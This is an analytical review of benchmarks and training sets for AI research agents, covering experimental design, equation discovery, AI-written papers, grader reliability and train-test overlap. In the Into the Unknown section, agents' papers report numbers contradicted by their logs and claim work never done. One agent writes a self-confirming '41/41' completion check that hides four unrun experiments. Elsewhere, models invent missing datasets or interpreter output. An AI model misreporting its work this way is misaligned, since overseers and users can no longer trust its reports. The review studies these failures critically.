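The agents were much better at reading old experiments than at planning new ones. Of the 406 criteria, 70 concern experimental design. Opus met 9% of these and Astra met 3%, while each met a little under half of the other 336. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

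In one task, the laboratory had treated cells with four compounds that kill them. Within 15 minutes, one compound had activated NF-κB, a signalling pathway involved in inflammation and cell survival, far more strongly than the others. The records did not show whether this activation caused the cells to die or merely accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second.

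Reilly and colleagues tested whether such criteria were unreasonable. They chose five tasks in which every agent had got a central decision wrong and added one sentence to each for GPT-6 Astra. In the NF-κB task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." With these additions, Astra made the laboratory's choice in all five tasks, and its score on the NF-κB task rose from 4 to 15 of the 20 criteria.

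This is good evidence that an agent could reach the laboratory's choices from the records, but weaker evidence for the company's conclusion that the models already have the knowledge and fail to recall it. An agent that has designed the right test and ranked it second needs little more than the one-sentence hint to get the answer. Each hinted task also ran only once, and a few more runs without the hint would have shown how often Astra's choice changes between runs anyway.

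Another of the five tasks concerns Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments for sequencing. All five agents chose the condition with the longer typical fragment, 238 base pairs against 210. They ignored a broad shoulder in the plot of fragment sizes, which showed that many pieces longer than 1,000 base pairs remained. The laboratory chose the other condition, which had no such shoulder. Astra agreed with the laboratory after a hint to look at the whole size distribution, but its score rose only from 35% to 40%.

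The laboratory's choice is probably the right standard in the Tn5 task, because the reason for it is visible in the data. Other choices may depend on which reagents were in the freezer or what the team had always done. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a blog post from Benchling, which also develops such tests, describes separating idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning as part of writing tasks. Biologists verified every LabBench task, which should remove the worst cases. But a laboratory usually follows up only one of its options, so its records can't show whether another would have been better. A fairer standard would be the choices of several biologists who saw the same records but didn't know what the laboratory did. Where they disagreed, the rubric could accept more than one answer.

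*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026; also written SciPIvot) uses researchers' corrections as the standard instead. The benchmark draws on 26 projects in which senior researchers supervised agents over six months and stepped in when a plan looked wrong. Each of its 248 cases presents the agent's plan and the corrected one, with the project record up to that point. In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent wanted to try a larger model. The researcher kept the small one, and a later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers. The best model setting preferred the correction in 63.5% of cases, compared with 73.4% for researchers new to the projects. At medium reasoning effort, four of the five models did worse than chance. This doesn't mean that they would choose worse than chance across a whole project,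 because every case begins with a plan that a model proposed and a person rejected. The team also kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied.

### Finding the equations of a simulated world

Software generates each world in Unsatz from equations that the evaluators know, so nobody has to judge which answer is right. The name plays on *ansatz*, physicists' word for the assumed form of a solution. Most earlier tests of equation discovery supply that form, for example as a fixed set of variables or a list of possible terms, but in Unsatz the agent has to decide what the equations contain.

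One world is a small ecosystem. The agent is told that sensors record two populations, that it can adjust a nutrient feed, and that it has 243 units to use on experiments. It isn't told about two hidden resources. Each population grows on a different resource and depletes the one the other needs, so the populations compete without interacting directly.

The agent can buy a run from chosen starting populations, add a sudden pulse to one population, hold a population fixed, or extend a run. It can also buy an assay, which gives the exact value of one hidden quantity at one moment. If it requests an assay of a third hidden quantity, it gets nothing back, so it can infer that there are only two.

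It then writes down equations with unknown coefficients. A simple first guess, with one population a, one resource r and a feed rate u, might be

da/dt = c₁·a·r − c₂·a  and  dr/dt = u − c₃·a·r.

The population grows by consuming the resource and otherwise dies off, while the feed replenishes the resource. The benchmark's software finds the values of c₁, c₂ and c₃ that best fit the purchased data, so an agent can't fail by fitting the curve badly. In this world, GPT-6 Astra used assays to establish that there were two hidden resources. It compared one-resource and two-resource models as results came in, and submitted a two-resource model.

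Ji and colleagues score the final model on experiments the agent never saw. These include starting conditions outside the range it could normally use, interventions it may not have been able to buy, and runs up to ten times longer than usual. For each of these groups of tests, the scorer divides the typical prediction error by the natural spread of the signal and averages the results. The worst group decides the outcome:

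E = largest group average of (prediction error / spread of the signal).

The agent solves the world if E is below 0.1. Astra's ecosystem model had an E of 0.091, so it passed. Worlds with built-in randomness have a similar test based on probabilities.

Its equations were still wrong about which population depletes which resource. Of the 230 submissions that passed across all worlds and models, 224 had different terms from the true equations, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. Ji and colleagues reasonably chose to score predictions, because different formulas can describe the same behaviour. But solving a world means only that the agent can predict its behaviour. An ecologist who wanted to know what each population consumes could have learned the wrong answer from equations that passed.

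The table shows how many worlds each model solved in November 2026, with one attempt at each.

| Model | Solved, of 80 | 95% interval | Changing over time (36) | Also varying in space (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 49–70% | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 37–58% | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 21–41% | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
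| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 20–39% | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 20–39% | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 19–38% | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 15–33% | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 14–31% | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 14–31% | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Astra's lead over Fable is unlikely to be chance, because Astra solved 12 of the 14 worlds that only one of the two models solved. The other seven models are too close to rank. Of the 64 worlds without randomness, Astra solved 39, while older methods, including standard equation-finding software and neural networks, together solved 14.

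To find out why agents failed, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to the data from each of the 490 failed attempts. In 55% of cases the fitted equations passed, and in another 37% they passed if the fit started from the true coefficients. Only 9% of the failures came from inadequate data, so the agents usually failed because they wrote the wrong equations.

The difference from LabBench, where choosing experiments was the agents' weakest skill, may be because poor choices matter less in Unsatz. Each budget is 2.5 to 4 times the smallest budget that was enough in calibration, and even randomly chosen experiments were enough on 27 of the 40 worlds where Ji and colleagues tried them. A biologist with material for two experiments has much less room for a poor choice.

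The overfitted ecosystem model mentioned earlier, by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, shows how an equation can go wrong while the fit improves. The first version had a term, −0.054b³, that kept population b from growing forever. The revision replaced it, and at the lowest feed rate the equation became

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b².

The right-hand side is positive whenever b is above 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97, and the population then grows without limit. The population never reached that level in DeepSeek's low-feed runs, so its data contained no evidence against the change. One hidden test started the population at 7.3, at a feed rate where unlimited growth begins above 1.8. The revision raised the model's test error from 0.29 to 126. Across all models, the last submission predicted worse than an earlier one in 235 of the 510 attempts with several submissions, although this rarely turned a pass into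 a failure.

### Papers that claim work nobody did

For Into the Unknown, Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that they believed nobody had published. The benchmark has no hidden equations to test answers against. Some of the follow-ups call for a better method, and about half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum calculation can tolerate before its result becomes useless.

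The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, along with the full list of conditions, and has no time limit. When it stops, the software restarts it to review its work, for up to five rounds. The finished paper must report the work truthfully (integrity), include all the required material (completeness), and present a result that meets the scientist's standard (sufficiency).

Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed the integrity check.

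For the integrity check, a grading agent reads the paper alongside the code and logs. It checks, for example, whether the reported numbers match the recorded results, whether the code does what the paper describes, and whether the tested agent used held-out data during development. Each paper has about 18 such criteria and fails the check if it misses any one of them. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the text claimed work that the tested agent hadn't completed.

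The all-or-nothing rule is harsh on careful agents. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity criteria but still failed on 4 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11. The other six agents failed on every paper, but they met only 54% to 67% of the criteria, so the rule's strictness doesn't explain their results.

In one of Claude Fable 5's runs, a false claim arose without any apparent plan to deceive. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that took the list of experiments from the same program. The check reported "41/41" runs complete, although four of the planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on the check in later reviews.

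*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. In one paper, 0.1000 is given as the result for a particular method. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but never as that result, and the closest match is a configuration setting. About four in five of the unsupported numbers also appeared in the files but belonged to something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is more common than invention, which fits the official grading, where hard-coded results were found in only two papers. Still, a value like 0.1000 could easily appear by chance among thousands of entries, so some of the numbers they class as misattributed may have been invented.

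The count of 114 also depends on the grader. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, twice as many passed as under GPT-6 Astra. But both graders ranked OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's agents and the open-weight agents in the same order.

The scientific targets among the scientists' conditions were probably achievable on many of the tasks, because 52 of the 135 papers were not faulted for missing them. Those papers fell short elsewhere, for example through thin analysis or departures from the required method. The most common failure, found in 128 papers, was inadequate documentation. The required files and records included a plan dated before the experiments and a log of each training run. Many papers published by people would probably fail that requirement too, although the agents were told about it from the start.

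*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests similar work on problems whose answers are known. For each of the 56 tasks, a physicist turned one of their own projects into a short brief, like one a research supervisor might give, that doesn't name a method. The original projects took about 270 days on average. The agent must produce numerical results, which a script checks, and a paper, which another agent grades against the physicist's rubric. To pass, an attempt needs correct numbers and every essential item on the rubric. The study covers 22 models in 26 configurations, with three attempts per task, and the best configuration passed 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). That is far better than zero, but the two sets of tasks differ too much for the gap to show the effect of having a known answer. Physicists who read the failed runs blamed loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition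 more than gaps in knowledge.

### A proof on the third day

In the same autumn, AI systems solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. One was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on inputs with no special pattern. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run.

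The conjecture turns a question about computers into one about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads its input T times and then answers yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. A simple example is

p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in p when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes p by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02.

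The conjecture is that if p varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could then read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until p hardly varies. This would give a good estimate of the quantum computer's answer after relatively few reads. So if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

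Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, accepted the proof before understanding it because the proof checker Lean had certified it and human experts had read and understood it (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). Later that month, he listed further AI proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis and one that settles how fast the work of multiplying large matrices must grow with their size (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

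Better models may partly explain why systems of this kind can prove such theorems when the best agents meet only two in five LabBench criteria. PSI used a model that nobody outside could test. Selection also contributes, because a company announces the problems its system solved, usually without saying how many it failed on, while every failure counts in a benchmark score. The largest factor is probably how much work it takes to check results.

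### Cheap checks and slow ones

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, but that takes much less work than checking the whole proof. A system can therefore try many approaches and discard the failures. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 300 attempts would produce at least one about 95% of the time, and the checker would identify it. The same system would score about 1% on a benchmark that allows one attempt per theorem.

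Zitnik and colleagues point out that feedback from experiments in biology is sparse, delayed and noisy. Suppose that one in ten hypotheses is true, and that an experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing 1,000 hypotheses would give positive results for 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so a positive result would be right only 64% of the time. A second independent positive result would raise the probability to about 97%, but the laboratory would have to pay for another experiment and wait for the cells to grow.

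Automation helps when the experiments are simple. Scientific American describes an AI-driven laboratory project that ran more than 36,000 tests of different reaction mixtures in two months, or roughly 600 a day, and made a protein about 40% more cheaply than an earlier benchmark. The NF-κB question can't be answered with fast mixing tests like these.

A quick check can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Unsatz agents immediately see the error on their own data, and DeepSeek relied on that number when it replaced a usable model with a much worse one. A completion check that returns "41/41" is just as quick and can mislead in the same way.

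Single-attempt scores therefore probably understate what AI can do in mathematics and other fields with fast, reliable checks. They are a better guide to laboratory work, where nobody can run 300 attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Even there, the scores depend on how well the rubrics describe good decisions.

Neither kind of evidence shows much about whether an agent can find a problem worth solving. Lean can verify proofs of trivial theorems as well as famous ones. People had judged the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture important long before an AI system worked on it, and some had built research programmes around it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes similarly of an earlier batch of AI results from OpenAI, "I feel their importance in my bones." Yuen had worked on one of the problems for a couple of years in graduate school.

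Into the Unknown comes closest to testing this kind of judgement, but its rubrics are weakest in that area. Lee and colleagues had the original authors read AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written each one. The grader agreed with all 41 of their judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal, although there were few successes to recognise. The rubrics missed a quarter of the authors' criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the grader disagreed with more than a third of the rest. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The grader had given the same paper a high mark for engaging with the literature because the paper compared its method with several others by name.

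## AutoSDT and D3-Gym: training tasks collected from research code

Agents need training tasks to get better at scientific programming, and benchmarks are too small to supply them. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks, and training on them would ruin them as a test. Adapting one program for the benchmark took Chen and colleagues' annotators at least 2.5 to 3 hours. At that rate, 5,000 tasks would take one person more than six years of full-time work.

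The Ohio State University group behind ScienceAgentBench has since used language models to collect two sets of training tasks from published research code. AutoSDT, from June 2025, pairs each instruction with a program. D3-Gym, from April 2026, adds a grader to each task.

### From a repository to a training pair

*AutoSDT* (Li, Moussa and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few keywords for each discipline, and GPT-4o adds related ones. Expanding "neuroscience" to terms such as "neuroimaging" raised the number of code repositories found in that field from 332 to 693. GPT-4o then reads each repository's introductory file and keeps it if the repository holds the code for a research paper.

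The second step selects programs. The software discards Python files of more than 1,000 lines and folders with names like "config" or "tests". GPT-4o keeps a remaining file if it carries out part of a scientific analysis, reads a dataset, and produces numbers or figures that someone could check. GPT-4o also lists the data and other files that each program needs.

Research code often fails outside the folder it was written in, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites each program to run by itself. Its instructions are to change imports and file paths and leave the analysis alone. The software runs the rewritten program and returns any error message, and Claude gets up to three tries before the program is dropped.

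GPT-4o writes the instruction last, based on the finished program. Its prompt specifies the kind of instruction a scientist would give a junior researcher. One resulting instruction is to group molecules by their chemical fingerprints, using a named algorithm and a similarity cut-off of 0.72, and save the groups to a text file.

The pipeline produced 5,404 tasks from 1,325 repositories, in the same four disciplines as ScienceAgentBench. Model fees came to $2,955, or 55 cents a task. The programs average 263 lines, more than four times the length of ScienceAgentBench's reference programs.

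### What experts found in 256 tasks

Nine experts, all co-authors of the paper, rated a random sample of 256 tasks.

| Question | Share answered yes |
|---|---|
| Is this a realistic task for a scientist in the field? | 93% |
| Does the instruction use the field's language correctly? | 91.4% |
| Is the instruction clear, with everything needed to start? | 73.4% |
| Does the program do the same as the original code? | 84.4% |
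| Is the program a valid solution? | 92.2% |

If the sample is typical, about 1,400 of the 5,404 tasks have unclear instructions and about 400 have wrong programs. Most of the unclear instructions don't describe the method in enough detail. For example, one task is to calculate the Rossby radius of deformation, a length scale used in studying oceans and the atmosphere, but the instruction gives only a latitude and longitude, which aren't enough to calculate it. The true share of unclear instructions may be higher, because the experts could see the program when they judged the instruction, which makes it easy to overlook a missing detail, as reviewers of ScienceAgentBench had done.

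One of the paper's examples has both kinds of fault. The task is to turn road maps into images in which each road is a white strip extending two metres to each side of its centre line. The instruction gives the output directory as `output_mask_path`, a variable in a program that the reader hasn't seen. That program, which a model trained on this pair learns as the right answer, converts metres to degrees by dividing by 111,000. This is about right for north–south distances but wrong for east–west ones away from the equator. At 50 degrees north, a strip along a north–south road would extend only about 1.3 metres to each side.

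### From four tasks to eight

Li and colleagues used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning, training a model to imitate example programs when given the matching instructions. The pairs contain no trajectories, so the model gets no examples of opening a data file, hitting an error and fixing it. That is a serious gap, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on ScienceAgentBench nearly doubled when it could run and repair its code. The pairs also lack graders, so a model can't attempt the tasks in training and have its own programs checked.

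The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder before and after this training. The 7B version has about 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote its program in one go, and the figures are averages of three runs. The DiscoveryBench scores are out of 100.

| Model | ScienceAgentBench success | Programs that ran and saved a file | DiscoveryBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.3% → 2.3% | 19.9% → 27.5% | 4.8 → 6.3 |
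| 14B | 4.3% → 5.9% | 26.5% → 35.0% | 6.4 → 7.3 |
| 32B | 3.9% → 7.8% | 28.4% → 36.0% | 6.9 → 8.1 |

The 32B model's success rate doubled, but only from about four tasks to eight. The three runs gave similar results, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the rise, but luck in the choice of tasks could. Even if the trained model solved the original four tasks and four more, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight.

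The 7B model did worse by about one task after training. Li and colleagues suggest that it was too small to learn from the data, but a one-task difference could easily be chance.

AutoSDT also reports that its trained 32B model matched the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 7.5%. In the same comparison, the November 2024 version scored 11.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18.6%.

All three models improved on DiscoveryBench, but by at most 1.5 points. Llama 3 had scored 11.5 on that benchmark without seeing any data, which is higher than the trained 32B model scored with the data. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues rebuilt the procedure and their version gives lower scores. GPT-4o, for example, scores 10.4 in theirs and 15.5 in the original.

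### D3-Gym's 565 verifiable environments

D3-Gym supplies the missing graders. Each task comes with its data, installed software, a reference solution and a grading script. D3-Gym calls this a verifiable environment because software can check whether an attempt succeeded. A model can try each task many times, and the successful attempts become its training examples.

The team started with 5,111 candidates from the AutoSDT pipeline and kept about one in nine.

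| Check | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from AutoSDT | 5,111 |
| Uses only real data from the repository, with no stand-ins for missing libraries | 1,586 |
| Runs without errors and produces output | 1,263 |
| Output is complete and meaningful | 565 |

The first check was necessary because AutoSDT's rewriting step sometimes invents a dataset when the original file is missing, even though its prompt forbids this. More than two-thirds of the candidates failed the check, which is a bad sign for the 5,404 AutoSDT pairs that never went through one. The experts who called 92.2% of the programs valid weren't asked whether the data were real, so their judgment doesn't quite contradict this result.

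Language models made the first and last checks and may have been too strict. GPT-5.2's verdicts matched a person's judgments on 48 of 52 outputs, and it wrongly rejected the other four. Each finished task cost about $3, including the cost of discarded candidates.

### Graders written by a model

Software projects often come with tests that a training set can reuse, but research code rarely does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore writes a grader for each task in two steps. It first reads the instruction, previews of the data and the reference output, then drafts a plan that specifies the metric and the passing score. In a separate call, it turns the plan into a script.

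One task is to estimate temperatures across Germany from 73 weather stations by kriging, a statistical method for filling in values between measured points. The grader compares the agent's map with the reference map and requires a typical error below 1.5 degrees. It also checks that the grid has the right size, that all temperatures fall between −10 and 40 degrees, and that northern and southern temperatures differ by more than half a degree.

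To test the method, PhD students spent 175 hours writing graders by hand for 50 other tasks. Both sets of graders then evaluated 424 programs written by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The percentages in *D3-Gym* imply the following counts.

| | Human-written grader passes it | Human-written grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated grader passes it | 39 | 33 |
| Generated grader fails it | 20 | 332 |

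The generated and human-written graders agree on 87.5% of programs, the figure the paper emphasises. But a grader that failed every program would agree with the human-written graders 86.1% of the time, because so few programs were right. Of the 72 programs that the generated graders accept, 33 fail the human-written test, so the counts don't support the paper's claim that the accepted programs reliably match those the human-written graders would accept.

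Some disagreements come from small differences in the pass mark. In a task on predicting how well chemicals dissolve, the human-written grader allows an error of up to 1.75 and the generated one allows up to 1.70. The human-written grader isn't always better. In a task on polymers, it would accept a model that predicts nearly the same value for every polymer, while the generated one requires the predictions to explain at least a tenth of the variation.

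The planning step seems to matter. With it, the generated graders accepted 66.1% of the programs that the human-written graders passed, but without it they accepted only 3.4%.

### Sampling and filtering the runs

Four Qwen3 models each produced 6,780 runs on the 565 tasks, which is 12 per task, although the paper reports 16. Each run consists of the model's reasoning and a final program. The software executes the program, and the run is used for training only if the grader accepts it, a procedure called rejection sampling.

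The share of accepted runs that are wrong depends on how often the model succeeds. The graders accepted 2,153 of Qwen3-32B's runs, or 32%. If they made errors at the same rates as in the test on 50 tasks, about one in six of those would be wrong, leaving several hundred bad examples. That share is much lower than 33 in 72 because correct programs seem to have been more common on the training tasks.

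The runs include the model's reasoning before it writes the program, which the AutoSDT pairs lack. But the program is executed only at the end, so a model trained on the runs, like one trained on the pairs, appears to get no examples of reading an error message and repairing the code.

The next table shows how much each model improved on the original ScienceAgentBench after training on its own accepted runs. The single-attempt figures are averages of three runs.

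| Model | Accepted runs | Success, one attempt | Success, best of three | Programs that ran and saved a file, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,126 | 4.9% → 6.9% | 6.9% → 11.8% | 19.6% → 23.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,306 | 6.5% → 10.1% | 11.8% → 12.8% | 29.7% → 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,788 | 9.1% → 13.1% | 13.7% → 19.6% | 35.3% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,153 | 14.7% → 18.9% | 19.6% → 27.4% | 36.3% → 43.8% |

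After training, the 32B model solved about 19 tasks on a single attempt, up from 15, and 28 when the best of three attempts counted, up from 20. No single row is strong evidence, but every model improved on every measure, which was not true of AutoSDT's models. Single-attempt gains are similar on SAB-Verified, the corrected benchmark. A fifth model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gained three points on a single attempt after training only on programs written by Qwen3-32B.

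The trained 32B model made 45% fewer mistakes about how the data were organised and 60% fewer about data types and array shapes. Logic errors became slightly more common, as more programs ran to the end and produced a wrong answer.

D3-Gym may be better training material than AutoSDT. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's best-of-three score was about 30% higher after training on D3-Gym than after training on AutoSDT, with less than half as many examples. The D3-Gym team attributes this to stricter filtering, but the difference is only about two tasks, roughly nine versus seven. The datasets also differ in who wrote their programs. AutoSDT's are adapted from researchers' code, while another Qwen3 model wrote D3-Gym's, perhaps in a style that is easier for a small Qwen3 model to imitate.

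All of these models score far below the best ones. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported ScienceAgentBench scores of 64.7% for Qwen3.8-Max and 54.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, apparently on one attempt. Both models could use a command line while they worked.

### What exclusion by repository leaves in

Both training sets leave out every repository that ScienceAgentBench used, and AutoSDT also leaves out those behind DiscoveryBench. This is a sensible minimum, because otherwise a model could train on the program that a test task came from. It is also stricter than the rule in *ScienceIDE* (2026), where the code-repair test tasks are new but come from the same codebases as the training tasks.

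Blocking repositories by name can miss copies of the same code, though. The German temperature task closely matches a lesson in the documentation of GeoStat Framework, a group of open-source tools for spatial statistics. The same code appears in Software Underground's *Transform 22*, a separate set of tutorials. If a benchmark had used one copy, a rule that blocked only that repository would have let the other through. Some ScienceAgentBench tasks come from online ArcGIS lessons, and blocking the benchmark's 31 listed repositories wouldn't exclude copies of those lessons elsewhere on GitHub. For their own training set, Zhang and colleagues also drop repositories that are near-duplicates of the ones the test tasks came from.

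A training task and a benchmark task can be nearly the same even when their code is different. GeoStat Framework also maintains PyKrige, a kriging library on ScienceAgentBench's list of sources, which also includes a lesson called "Analyze urban heat using kriging". A model that has practised kriging on German temperatures will probably do better on a kriging task that uses city temperatures. That improvement is real learning and useful to a geographer, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on a method it hadn't practised.

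Training and benchmark tasks can also share datasets. The task table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the chemistry library DeepChem as the source of the ClinTox task. Excluding DeepChem's repository removes its ClinTox programs but not other projects that use ClinTox to predict toxicity, and AutoSDT accepts programs that load a public dataset through a library function. Neither paper reports a search for shared datasets, so the extent of this overlap is unknown.

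The least visible overlap between these training sets and ScienceAgentBench is in the people who worked on them. Seven of the nine experts who rated AutoSDT's tasks had helped to build or check ScienceAgentBench, and three of D3-Gym's authors had worked on it. This isn't improper, and people who know a test well are well placed to build practice material for it. But programs in AutoSDT also use the same folders as those in ScienceAgentBench, reading from `benchmark/datasets` and saving to `pred_results`. Some of AutoSDT's eight-point gain in valid programs may therefore come from learning where to save output for the benchmark.

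Tests designed by other groups would help separate the two. Zhang and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 2,153 D3-Gym runs and tested it on six benchmarks, two of them in two versions. Its ScienceAgentBench score rose from 34.3% to 36.2%, but its average over the eight results fell from 44.3% to 41.9%. It lost the most, about eight points each, on open-ended BixBench questions and on BioMysteryBench, another test of biological data analysis. These results are consistent with D3-Gym's gains being specific to ScienceAgentBench.

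However, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival training set, and there is a simpler explanation. The number of runs exactly matches the number that Qwen3-32B contributed, and that model scored only 14.7% on ScienceAgentBench when it produced them, so Qwen3.5-27B was imitating a much weaker model. It also had to work through a command line in the tests, while the runs it had learned from went straight from reasoning to a finished program. In a fairer trial, Qwen3.5-27B would attempt the 565 tasks itself, with the same tools as in the tests, and train on the attempts that passed.

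## Training on recorded runs, and how separate the test sets are

Unlike the training examples in AutoSDT and D3-Gym, a full trajectory includes the agent's false starts, such as when it misreads a column, gets an error message and tries again. Training on trajectories should therefore teach a model more of the work. But trajectories that come from a benchmark's own questions or files also make the training data more similar to the test. DSGym has both a test suite and a training set, and its results show signs of both effects.

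### From 3,700 candidates to 2,000 training runs

Nie and colleagues used some of the questions in QRData and DABStep as seeds for new ones. An agent gets a seed question without its answer, along with the data files and background information. It explores the files and writes new questions that differ from the seed in meaning as well as wording. It must also run code to produce a reference answer for each new question, which guards against questions that the data can't answer.

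An agent then attempts each new question several times, each time in a fresh workspace. The model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, is high enough that the runs differ. A judge model evaluates each question and run together using six criteria.

| Criterion | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Clarity and feasibility | The question is unambiguous and solvable |
| Educational value | The question is complex enough to learn from |
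| Exploration | The agent looked at the data sufficiently |
| Execution | The code ran, or the agent repaired it |
| Alignment | The code addresses the question asked |
| Plausible answer | The outputs support the answer, and it agrees with the reference |

A last filter drops questions that merely reword their seed. The 3,700 candidate questions yielded 2,000 pairs of a question and a run.

The execution criterion allows runs in which the agent made an error and fixed it, so the training data includes examples of repair. The check on the answer is weaker because a model wrote the reference answer. If the agent that wrote the question misunderstood a column and the agent that solved it made the same mistake, their answers agree and the run can pass.

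### Imitation and reward

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict what the teacher model wrote at each point in a run. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the quantity to reduce is

loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it).

The teacher's next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The sum usually covers only the tokens that the agent wrote. The model sees the printed results of the agent's code as context but isn't trained to produce them, since that would train it to make up results. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about four billion parameters, for six passes over the 2,000 examples.

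In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the grader's result serves as the reward. Test questions can be used for this with little change. In one task table from Hugging Face, a question is about the most common job interest among new coders. The table lists the answer, "Web Development", with a matching rule and a numerical tolerance. A program could use that row to grade a test or to reward a training run. Nie and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. One obstacle they mention is that a single score at the end of a long run doesn't show which step went wrong.

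Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, combined the two methods to train a family of models called DataMind. A correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1, with shorter answers earning more, so that the model can't win by padding its answer until the judge accepts it. A wrong answer earns 0, or −0.1 if the format is wrong too. The model attempts each question four times, and the training compares the attempts:

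advantage = (reward − average reward of the four) / their standard deviation.

If one of the four attempts earns 1 and the other three earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the steps of the successful run more likely. When all four succeed or all four fail, the comparison provides no training signal, and the model learns only by imitating the teacher on that question.

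The weight on imitation starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.05. With this schedule, the 7B model averaged 68.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for imitation alone, 58.0% for reinforcement learning alone, and 63.4% for one after the other.

### DataMind and Jupyter Agent

DataMind's training questions concern about 4,000 spreadsheets from Kaggle and about 2,000 databases, mostly from existing training sets for database queries. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions, sometimes chaining several so that each answer fed into the next. DeepSeek-V3.1 then attempted each question three times, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, kept the question only if the three answers agreed. When they didn't, DeepSeek-V3.1 received the judge's criticism and tried again. Removing the agreement filter hurt results more than any other change to how runs were selected. Choosing at random among agreeing runs worked about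 as well as letting the judge choose the best.

Hugging Face's *Jupyter Agents* (2025) describes a training set that began with two terabytes of Kaggle notebooks, about 90% of them duplicates. Qwen3-32B scored the notebooks for educational quality and wrote questions answerable from them. Qwen3-Coder-480B then solved the questions in new notebooks. When a dataset was unavailable, a language model simulated the Python interpreter and made up the output, which sets a bad example for a model learning data analysis. The answer in a new notebook could also differ from the one in the original.

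| | DSGym | DataMind | Jupyter Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data files | QRData and DABStep | Kaggle and database training sets | Kaggle |
| Main check | Judge with six criteria | Agreement of three runs | A model checks each answer against the original notebook |
| Training runs | 2,000 | 11,707 | 51,389 |
| Method | Imitation | Imitation and reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| Models trained | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 14B | Qwen3-4B |

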